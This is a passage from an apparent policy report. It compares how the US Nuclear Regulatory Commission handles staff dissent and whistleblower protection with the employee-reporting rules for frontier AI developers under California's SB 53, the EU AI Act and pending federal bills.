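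In the first outside assessments, according to EHS Today, assessors rated the corrective action program "marginal" in six of seven categories and "unsatisfactory" in the seventh, identifying trends. Operations had improved but were still inconsistent. FENOC also brought in an independent team to help interpret its October 2004 employee survey, then presented the results of the outside safety culture assessment to a cross-section of employees that December.

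In April 2005, more than a year after the restart, the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, then a record, for the safety problems that had led to the corrosion. The fine came too late to explain the earlier changes. As at Millstone, the shutdown gave the company a much stronger incentive to satisfy the NRC.

Lochbaum, usually a critic of the agency, judged in 2017 that its intervention at Davis-Besse had succeeded and that its effects had lasted. He acknowledged that the plant had since reported safety problems, but attributed them to causes such as poor maintenance, deficient procedures and equipment failures rather than a poor safety culture. That distinction is hard to maintain, because poor maintenance also contributed to the problems in 2002. A fairer conclusion is that nothing as serious as the corrosion had happened since.

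### How the NRC changed its own oversight

In May 2004, GAO credited the NRC with requiring more thorough inspections of vessel heads and training its inspectors better. But it found that the agency had no plans to fix three broader weaknesses in how it detected early signs of declining safety, decided whether to shut down a plant, and followed up after incidents. The NRC disagreed with two of GAO's five recommendations, but GAO stood by them. One called for better ways to spot problems early, and the other called for specific guidance on shutdown decisions.

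The NRC had given the inspectors at Davis-Besse a procedure for reviewing employee concerns programs and some guidance on work environments, but almost nothing on how to assess safety culture as a whole, so they relied partly on documents from international nuclear agencies.

The NRC revised its oversight process in 2006 to take more account of safety culture. Inspectors began to classify the causes of their findings by aspects of safety culture, such as decision-making and the handling of reported problems, so that the agency could look for patterns. If a plant's performance fell far enough, the NRC could ask the company for an independent assessment of its safety culture, and the agency would conduct its own assessment at the worst performers. These assessments depend on the NRC first noticing that a plant is in trouble, so they might not have helped at Davis-Besse in 2001, when the agency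 still considered the plant's owner a good performer.

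## How NRC staff dissent from the agency's own decisions

In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but the agency shelved it and the reactor kept running. An NRC employee who thinks such a decision is wrong has two formal ways to object. While a document is under staff review, a reviewer can file a non-concurrence, a written refusal to endorse the draft. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can challenge it with a differing professional opinion.

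NRC employees rarely dispute the agency's decisions formally. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, estimated in *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) that they do so about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. In March 2026 the agency sharply cut the time it allows for resolving these disputes.

### Objecting to a draft

Several people usually have to approve an NRC document before it goes out. Lochbaum gives the example of a 2014 inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the draft, three of them twice. Any of them who disagreed and could not settle the matter with colleagues could have recorded a non-concurrence and filled in a form that requires a formal written response. An inspector outside this group would have had to wait until the report was issued and then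 file a differing professional opinion.

The NRC can go ahead with a decision despite a non-concurrence. While NRC staff were preparing their 2026 plan to cut inspections, they received a non-concurrence about the test for deciding which problems are too minor to record. They told the commissioners about it and attached it to the plan, with a manager's response, in a non-public enclosure. The commissioners approved the plan and told the staff to revise the test, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The commissioners could therefore read the objection, but nobody outside the agency can judge whether it was sound or whether the manager answered it.

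An employee who loses at this stage can raise the same concern again as a differing professional opinion once the document is final.

### Taking an opinion through the process

The rules for differing professional opinions are in Management Directive 10.159, which the NRC (2023) last revised in full in July 2023. Suppose the agency has just agreed to let plants test a certain type of valve every six years instead of every two, but an NRC engineer thinks the valves could fail between tests.

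The engineer should normally discuss this informally first, with their own managers or with those responsible for the new position. If that fails, the engineer fills in a form describing the agency's position, their own view, the likely consequences if the NRC keeps its position, and possible alternatives. They rate the issue high, medium or low for urgency, safety significance and complexity. They can also name people they would like on the review panel.

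The program does not accept anonymous opinions. An engineer who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the form and relay messages, but a Freedom of Information Act request might still expose the engineer's name.

The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen the form. They can turn it down if it belongs in another process, such as a personnel grievance, or if the NRC has already considered the issue and the engineer has no significant new information. They can also try "rapid resolution", which usually means a meeting between the engineer and the official who will decide the case. If the two agree on a way forward, the engineer withdraws the opinion and the case closes.

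Otherwise, a panel, normally of three NRC employees, reviews the opinion. The program manager, the director of enforcement, the official who will decide the case, and the engineer all have a say in choosing the panel. One member normally comes from the engineer's list. The chair is a senior executive or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the engineer's direct supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped write the disputed position.

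The panel agrees on a written summary of the issues with the engineer and generally limits its review to those issues. It can examine records, interview staff and consult outside experts, for example at a national laboratory. It should ignore the engineer's qualifications and possible motives, which is sensible because an employee with a grudge can still be right about a technical problem.

The panel can only make recommendations. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. The main weakness of the process is therefore that it asks officials to overrule their own office. But the official must explain the decision in writing, and the engineer receives the panel's report, so it would be awkward to reject a strong report without a good reason.

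An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal, but a contractor can't appeal. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, but the commissioners hear those from offices that report directly to them. Whoever hears the appeal chooses how to review it, without a new panel, and their decision is final.

During this process, the engineer must carry out any work that follows from the agency's final decision, even while disagreeing with it. Managers may not retaliate against the engineer or lower their performance rating for using the program. The engineer also keeps the right to go to the NRC's inspector general, Congress, or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers.

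When the case closes, the engineer can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name. Managers decide whether to publish it, and the official who ruled on the opinion makes the final decision on which parts to release. If a published opinion concerns a document on which the NRC is seeking public comment, the agency must mention the opinion in its Federal Register notice. This could matter a great deal to outsiders, who might otherwise assume the agency's experts all agreed.

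### The Diablo Canyon earthquake opinion

Michael Peck tried both routes in a dispute about earthquakes at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast where he had been the NRC's senior resident inspector. In 2008 scientists identified the Shoreline fault, which runs less than half a mile from the reactors. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), later analyzed how strongly the fault could shake the plant. Peck concluded from this analysis that the Shoreline fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than the earthquake its license required the safety equipment to survive.

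PG&E and the NRC instead relied on a 1970s evaluation of the plant for a large earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri. The estimated shaking from the three faults was no worse than the shaking considered in that evaluation. Peck replied that the Hosgri evaluation had used less conservative methods and did not replace the ordinary standard in the license.

Peck filed an unsuccessful non-concurrence over an inspection report in 2012. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the reactors should not run until PG&E had shown that they met the standard or the NRC had changed the license. A panel reviewed his argument, and the head of the NRC's reactor office rejected it in May 2014. Peck appealed. The Associated Press reported on the dispute that August, while the appeal was pending. In September Mark Satorius, then the executive director for operations, rejected the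 appeal, and the NRC released the case file.

The process took about 14 months and did not stop the reactors. The NRC had asked every US plant for a new earthquake study after the 2011 Fukushima accident, so Peck's opinion does not explain the one PG&E carried out. Peck got a reasoned answer and a public record of the disagreement. As in George Galatis's dispute at Millstone, whether the plant was dangerous was a separate question from whether it matched its license. The Hosgri comparison answers the question about danger better than the one about the license.

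Outsiders can't reliably work out how often dissenting opinions succeed from Peck's case or the public files. An engineer who wins through rapid resolution withdraws the opinion, and the NRC keeps withdrawn files for internal use, so the easiest victories are missing from the public record. Other files normally become public only if managers agree. Success is also hard to define, since an official can reject an engineer's main argument and still order follow-up work in response to it.

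### Whether staff trust the process

The inspector general, the NRC's internal watchdog, surveys NRC employees every few years. About 3,000 people answered in 2012. Lochbaum reports that 69% of the workforce was willing to use the two dissent programs, but 15% would not use the differing professional opinion program and 18% thought using it would hurt their careers. Only 61%, he reports, thought people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

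Lochbaum compared the 69% with his hard-to-trace figure of 70% for Davis-Besse workers who felt free to raise concerns. He objected that the NRC made plants fix such problems but only had to survey its own staff again a few years later. His complaint about the double standard is fair, but the comparison is weak because the questions were different. Someone may be willing to argue with a manager but not to fill in a form and spend months in front of a panel.

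Lochbaum's 2017 report for the Union of Concerned Scientists contains at least one apparent mistake. It gives 15% as the share of staff who *were* willing to use the opinion program, but his earlier article gives 15% as the share who were not. The report also says that 39% of staff did not believe they could report the truth without fear. That is everyone outside the 61%, so it probably includes people who were unsure.

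The report's evidence from people who had actually dissented is more worrying. It gives these figures for employees who used the programs in 2013.

| What they reported afterward | After a non-concurrence | After a differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance appraisals | 75% | 11% |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% | 22% |
| Verbal abuse by supervisors or other managers | 25% | Not given |
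| Relocation or reassignment | Not given | 22% |

The smallest groups that fit these percentages are eight people for non-concurrences and nine for differing professional opinions. If the groups were that size, six people thought a non-concurrence had hurt their appraisals, and one thought a differing professional opinion had. The percentages also rely on employees' own accounts, which don't establish that any manager retaliated.

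An NRC working group studied retaliation against agency staff in 2018. Its recommendations included a neutral fact-finding process for allegations, according to Utility Dive. The 2023 directive refers employees to an agency policy on handling such allegations, so the NRC has at least created a formal procedure.

Later surveys give little sign that trust improved. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) found that employees were concerned about negative consequences from using either program. Scores for the dissent processes were significantly lower than in 2009 and 2012.

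The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) received responses from 2,132 of 2,802 employees. Fewer than half of the answers about the dissent processes were favorable, but this does not mean most were unfavorable, because employees could also answer that they had no opinion. The score had fallen slightly since 2015, and trust in management had fallen much more. Non-supervisory employees were significantly less favorable about the dissent processes than the agency as a whole, while senior and middle managers were much more favorable. Managers relying on their own impressions would therefore have thought better of these processes than their likely users did.

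Some people interviewed before the 2020 survey thought the agency had already fixed the programs. Some of the NRC's leaders thought that fear of reprisal had become less of a problem but that tighter schedules might lead to new disagreements about safety.

Official findings of wrongdoing are rare. Nieh (2026), the NRC's chairman, told Congress in June that the agency had no confirmed violations of its whistleblower-protection standards for supervisors in fiscal 2025. This is weak evidence that nobody suffered for dissenting, because some employees never complain.

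### The March 2026 revision

The NRC revised both programs in March 2026. Nuclear News gives the old and new timelines in business days.

| Type of dissent | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 on average or typically | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | Goal of 135, which the NRC did not always meet | 11–21 |

King said that the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes and that many of them were "not all that safety significant". He did not want to "spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important".

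Congress had also told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to update its process for differing opinions so that any effect on the agency's decisions and schedules is "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". Executive Order 14300 added pressure by calling for a more efficient agency culture. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, made a similar case in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), arguing that the NRC should hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

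The NRC plans to save time in three ways. Staff use a new screening tool to rank each dispute by its importance to safety, and the agency puts more resources into the more important ones. Staff also check whether the NRC has already addressed the issue, to avoid repeating work. Finally, employees assigned to a dispute work on it full time until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs.

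Full-time work could explain much of the time saved. The 2023 directive allowed 75 business days for a panel's report. If three panel members each spent one day a week on an opinion, they would do 45 days of work in total over that period. Working full time, they could do the same amount in 15 business days. That would leave six days of the longest new target for everything else, including screening the opinion, choosing the panel and making the decision. Those steps could take 60 business days under the 2023 directive, including 10 for rapid resolution.

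Some steps don't get faster when people work full time. An outside laboratory, for example, may need weeks to run a calculation. Under the 2023 directive, the panel also had to wait up to 10 business days for the employee to comment on the summary of issues, which would take nearly half of the longest new target.

The NRC tested the new approach on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. These pilots show that the agency can move quickly, but not that the reviews were as good. Neither involved a differing professional opinion, for which the planned cut in review time is larger. A better test would have independent engineers review a sample of fast decisions without knowing the outcome, to see whether they reach the same conclusions.

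### Whether speed and screening weaken the review

The case for fast review is strongest for non-concurrences, because a dispute over a draft can hold up the final document. A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted, so a slow review need not delay anything. A faster review may mainly help the dissenter, but if the valve engineer is right, it will also reduce the time plants spend following a dangerous testing schedule.

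The screening tool creates a different problem, because people often file these opinions when they disagree with the agency about how dangerous something is. If NRC staff rank a dispute as minor at the start, they may decide the main question before anyone has studied it. Peck thought the earthquake issue justified keeping two reactors shut, while his managers saw no significant safety concern. A screener who shared the managers' view would have given his opinion fewer resources. The 2023 form asked the person filing to rate the issue, which is a partial safeguard if screeners must explain any disagreement with that rating.

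The check for repeated issues is easier to defend because the 2023 directive already excluded issues that the NRC had considered under the program, unless there was significant new information. But a screener could mistake a new argument for an old complaint, for example because both concern the same valve.

The ADVANCE Act does not clearly require such short targets. Congress asked for delays in proportion to an issue's importance, which would allow a long review of a serious issue. The longest new target for a differing professional opinion is 21 business days, or about a month. In the 2023 directive, the NRC said the program should not become "a schedule-driven process" that overlooked the safety significance and complexity of an issue. King says the changes will not make reviews less thorough. The agency can presumably still extend a difficult case, and how readily it does so will matter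 more than the average review time.

The new timelines were also introduced while the NRC was rewriting most of its rules. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that President Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner and required White House review of all the agency's draft rules. An employee who objects to a rule may now be opposing something the White House wants, which could make dissent feel riskier even if the procedure stays the same.

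In September 2026 two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its changes under the executive order, along with management's responses. In their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), they gave the agency 15 days to reply and counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the overhaul. A low number of objections would be as hard to interpret as a low number of allegations at a plant. The management responses would be more informative, because readers could check whether a fast review had addressed the objecting engineer's argument.

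## What frontier AI developers must already offer their employees

California requires the largest AI developers to give some of their employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The NRC has no general rule requiring this of nuclear plants. But California has not assigned any inspector to check whether employees trust the channel.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act. Congress had considered several bills but passed none by early December 2026.

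### Who counts as a covered employee in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties, including the internal channel, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Suppose such a company announces that its new model passed a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An employee who evaluates models knows that the company ran the test only on an earlier, weaker version.

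The evaluator has special protection if they are a "covered employee". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in an online archive, defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include deaths caused by a model that escapes control and certain thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but a colleague who maintains the billing system and happened to see the test log probably doesn't. The definition does not mention contractors. The nuclear ban on retaliation does not depend on job duties, and it covers contractors' employees.

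Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed the definition of who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

The billing engineer still has some protection, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the result. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for people who are not covered employees. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer could report the misleading announcement as a violation.

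The engineer would have much less protection for reporting a danger that broke no rule. But a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so any employee can also report a breach of the framework as a violation. Employees therefore have more to report if the company promises to test every version of a model than if it promises to test "as appropriate".

### Which reports are protected

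A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger".

Catastrophic risk has a high threshold. The developer's activities must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An employee who expected a model to cause 20 deaths would have to find a violation to report instead. A nuclear plant worker can report a possible violation involving one valve without estimating how many deaths could result.

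The employee can take the information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The state's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, even though SB 53 makes it responsible for collecting safety incident reports from developers and the public. An employee who sends a report there might have to rely on the general whistleblower law for protection.

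SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts or policies to prevent these disclosures. They must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

The rules for proving retaliation closely match those in section 211, the nuclear statute, including the "contributing factor" test and the heavier burden on the employer. The main difference is that the employee can go straight to state court, which can award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

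The court can also grant temporary relief before it decides the case. It must consider whether the alleged retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and its order stays in force during an appeal. An order to keep the evaluator employed until the case is decided would achieve much of what the NRC hoped to achieve with a holding period. The NRC dropped that idea in 1998, partly because of doubts about its authority over pay, a problem California avoided by leaving the decision to a judge.

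### The anonymous internal channel

A large developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting the same kinds of danger or violation. Employees only need to believe in good faith that their information indicates such a danger or violation, which is a lower standard than the one for protected disclosures.

The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. To do this, it needs a way to reach people who report anonymously, such as the report numbers and PINs that Duke Energy uses at its nuclear plants. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

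The duty to inform directors goes further than the NRC's guidance, which generally asks only that a concerns program's staff report to senior management. This duty makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also credits SB 53 with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

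But the word "reasonable" leaves most of the design to the company. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could tell the evaluator every month for a year that it was still investigating. The law also does not require the investigator to be independent of the managers involved. If the evaluator accuses a research manager who is not an officer or director, the section does not bar that manager from helping to run the investigation.

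Enforcement is also weak. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties don't cover failing to run the internal channel. An employee may be able to sue over a missing channel, but few people would sue their employer over that. Describing the channel in the published framework would make it easier to enforce, because breaking the framework carries a penalty, but that also gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out.

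From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. It will not cover reports that stay inside companies, so nobody will be able to compare the number of internal concerns with the number of outside allegations, as the NRC could at Millstone, unless an AI developer publishes its own count.

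SB 53 also doesn't require the attorney general to answer the employee. The NRC normally writes to a worker within 30 days and again when it closes the case. An evaluator in California who reports a concern to both the company and the state might get monthly updates from the company but no reply from the state.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that covers reports of breaches of many EU rules. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer penalizes someone who made a report, it generally has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

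The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, former workers and job applicants. It works through national laws, which differ on points such as whether a company must accept anonymous reports. It mainly covers breaches of law, but this limit matters less than it does for a billing engineer in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores a danger is likely to be breaking the law.

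People can also report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Its reporting tool opened in November 2025 to people with a professional connection to a model's developer. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where people who report anonymously can answer the office's follow-up questions and check the progress of their report. The tool is the closest AI equivalent of the NRC's allegation program, although the page gives no figures on how many people have used it or what the office did with their reports.

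Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that early users of the tool would have no legal protection from their employers. That protection applies from August 2, 2026, eight months after the tool's launch, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

It may still not help an evaluator in San Francisco. The AI Office would presumably want the evaluator's information, but if an American company fired them in California, it would mainly have to answer to American courts. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities but not to foreign ones. The evaluator would be safer reporting to California's attorney general first and then to the AI Office.

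The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further into workplace culture. In its chapter on safety and security, developers who sign it agree to promote a healthy "risk culture". Its examples of what this looks like include:

- anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns
- internal channels that people actively use
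- yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy
- no retaliation against people who take information about serious risks to the authorities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code. Its treatment of culture resembles the NRC's policy on safety-conscious work environments and shares that policy's main weakness. The code mentions staff surveys only as an example, so a company can sign it without ever asking employees whether they are afraid to raise concerns.

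### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, didn't require an internal reporting channel or add protection for whistleblowers. Employees in New York can instead use section 740 of the state's labor law. It protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not they work in risk management. So a billing engineer in New York may have better protection for reporting a lawful but dangerous practice than one in California, even though California has the more detailed AI whistleblower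 law. But section 740 doesn't require the company to set up an anonymous channel or tell its directors about reports.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect more people than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with support from both parties, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions in May 2025. A companion bill is before the House.

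The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report to a manager with authority to act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* argues that the bill's most important feature is that it covers reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as violations, since many serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal.

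An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. They would usually have six years to bring a claim, compared with 180 days under section 211. A company could not make employees give up these rights by contract or force them into arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. The most serious may be in the definition of a reportable danger, which covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. They argue that a company could cite any response, however superficial, to claim that the employee had no protection. The phrase could also cause trouble when a company retaliates quickly. If the company fires the evaluator the day after they report the flawed test, it has had little time to respond,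 so it may not yet have failed to respond appropriately. A court might still protect the evaluator, who needs only a reasonable belief, but the bill would be clearer without the phrase.

The bill also appears to exclude people who work for independent testing organizations. A developer may give such an organization early access to a model without paying it, so the organization's researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. These researchers may be the first to notice that the developer has reported only the favorable results. Gitau and colleagues cite a precedent from financial law. Two senators complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the public company. Congress later amended the act to cover subsidiaries.

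Another problem is that double back pay may not cover the losses of AI employees who are paid largely in stock. Suppose a researcher is out of work for a year and loses $300,000 in salary and $900,000 in unvested stock. If a court counted only the salary, double back pay would be $600,000, half of what the researcher lost. The law on unvested stock is unsettled, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention it explicitly. They also want protection for employees whose visas depend on their jobs, and for people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. Nuclear workers have had a version of this last protection since 1992.

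The bill contains no fine for retaliation, and Gitau and colleagues suggest one of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be up to $100 million, over 400 times the $232,000 fine that Saint Lucie's owner faced. The bill would protect people who speak up, but it would not require companies to create an internal channel for receiving their concerns.

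### Other bills in Congress

An earlier House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), included a section against retaliation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the whistleblower protections the best-thought-out part of the draft and indicates that they did not carry over into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. The earlier draft would also have overridden parts of SB 53 on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

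Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. It is now one of three main proposals, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's employee protections look safe from them.

The debate over these bills has centered on government evaluators and the power to block dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), a press release from the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, emphasizes safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, and does not mention whistleblowers. This is only weak evidence about the bill's text, since a press release can leave out a whole section, but it does suggest that employee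 channels are not a selling point.

### What the companies promise

Some developers had channels before SB 53 required them. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees it. A report about that officer could go to members of the board. The officer would update the board on substantial cases and overall trends. The channel is for breaches of the policy, so it is less useful to an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

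In 2024, the press reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of stock they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms. Later that year, it published its Raising Concerns Policy, which recognizes employees' right to take concerns to government agencies. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline.

Google DeepMind's staff can use the helpline listed in Google's general Code of Conduct, which also forbids retaliation. A general ethics office is accustomed to handling complaints about harassment or conflicts of interest. It would need a specialist's help to judge whether a test of a model's bioweapons capabilities was sound, and at an AI company the available specialists may work for the manager who approved the test.

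None of these documents commits the company to publishing how many concerns its employees raise or what happens to those concerns, so the company could keep problems with its handling of them private. Disclosure in the nuclear industry is patchy too, but auditors at the Tennessee Valley Authority read 50 concerns program files and reported publicly that 11 lacked a record of the necessary follow-up.

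Outside audits might eventually help. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could interview employees and read a sample of their reports, but they would have no reason to if their contracts covered only the models.

| Function | Nuclear plants | Who verifies that it works | Frontier AI developers | Who verifies that it works |
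|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Employee concerns program; optional unless the NRC orders one | The company; NRC inspectors sometimes interview workers | Anonymous process, required of large developers by SB 53; general channel required by the EU directive | SB 53 names no outside body; in the EU, it depends on national law |
| Government channel | NRC allegation program | The NRC, which publishes yearly figures | California attorney general's hotline; EU AI Office's tool | The attorney general must publish yearly figures from 2027; the Commission runs its own tool |
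| Protection against retaliation | Section 211 and NRC rules | The Department of Labor and the NRC investigate complaints | SB 53 and general state law; the EU directive | Mainly courts, after an employee brings a case |
| Willingness to speak up | NRC policy; expected but not required | The NRC, mostly after allegations rise | EU Code of Practice; voluntary | The AI Office, for companies that signed |
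| Companies' own promises | Policies beyond what the NRC requires | The company, unless an NRC order covers them | Hotlines and reporting policies | The company, unless the promise is in its SB 53 framework |

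## Which parts of the nuclear regime could be required of AI developers

A legislature can order an AI developer to set up a concerns program, just as it orders employers to post notices or keep records. Only a regulator that can withhold something the developer needs can force it to accept an outside overseer, as the NRC did at Millstone, and the United States has no such regulator for AI. Nobody has tried most of the nuclear measures on an AI developer, so any judgment of how they would work is an inference from the nuclear record and the text of AI laws.

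### An evaluator and a shortened test

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco plans a ten-day test of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Managers stop the test after four days, with 160 of the 400 tasks done, because the release is only two weeks away. The model hasn't crossed the company's danger threshold so far, but the hardest tasks were scheduled last. One of the five evaluators thinks the company can't know whether the model is safe to release.

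At a nuclear plant, the equivalent might be managers stopping a 24-hour test of an emergency pump after eight hours, two weeks before they restart the reactor. The table compares the case of a technician who complains about this with the evaluator's case.

| Step | Nuclear technician | AI evaluator | The AI route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report it inside the company | The plant logs the problem and decides whether the pump can still do its job | SB 53's anonymous channel, with monthly updates | Open, but nobody has to decide anything before the release |
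| Point to a violation | The plant's license or procedures set the length of the test | The company's own safety framework may or may not set it | May stop here if the framework is vague |
| Tell the government | A resident inspector or the NRC's hotline | California's attorney general or a federal authority | Open, but SB 53 doesn't require a reply |
| Get the government to check | An inspector reads the pump's log and can watch a retest | SB 53 creates no inspectors | Stops, unless the attorney general investigates |
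| Keep the equipment out of use | The NRC can order the plant not to restart | No AI statute gives a US regulator this power | Stops |
| Recover a lost job | The Department of Labor | A California court | Open |

The evaluator's first obstacle is finding a violation. If the company promised in its published framework to run all 400 tasks, stopping early breaks the framework, and SB 53 penalizes that. But the company may have promised only "appropriate" testing, and it may openly state that it ran 160 tasks. The evaluator would then need reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger, which is hard to establish when the missing tasks are the ones most likely to reveal it. The technician doesn't need to show danger, because the 16 missing hours are a possible violation whether or not the pump works.

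The next obstacle is getting someone to look at the test. The attorney general could ask for the log, but SB 53 doesn't provide the office with staff who routinely read such logs and can judge their quality. The EU is further along because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, restrict it on the EU market. The evaluator could write to the EU's AI Office, but would have less protection against retaliation by an employer in California.

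Blocking the release in the United States would depend on informal pressure. Hashim and colleagues write that Senator Schiff's proposal to require approval of new models would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, so a call to the right official might delay the release. But the evaluator has no legal way to make that official examine the test, and the administration could drop the practice without a vote in Congress.

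If the company fires the evaluator, the evaluator can sue under SB 53. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that an employer may argue that a safety tester who reports a problem was only doing their job, and so was not blowing the whistle. That argument should fail under SB 53, which reserves its special protection for people whose job is to deal with these risks, but other states' laws vary. The pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act could leave out employees who report violations of state AI law, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. The Act might therefore not protect this evaluator, since a breach of SB 53 is probably the only violation they could have found.

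An employer's motive for firing someone would be as hard to prove at an AI developer as it is at a nuclear plant. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most colleagues deciding whether to object to the next launch.

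A holding period, during which the employee is still paid while someone examines the complaint, would reassure those colleagues, but it would have to cover more than salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers was about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. An engineer who kept only the salary would lose about half their income. Ganz and Koch also want foreign workers to get temporary permission to stay in the country, because they may otherwise lose their visas before a court hears the case.

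### A concerns program

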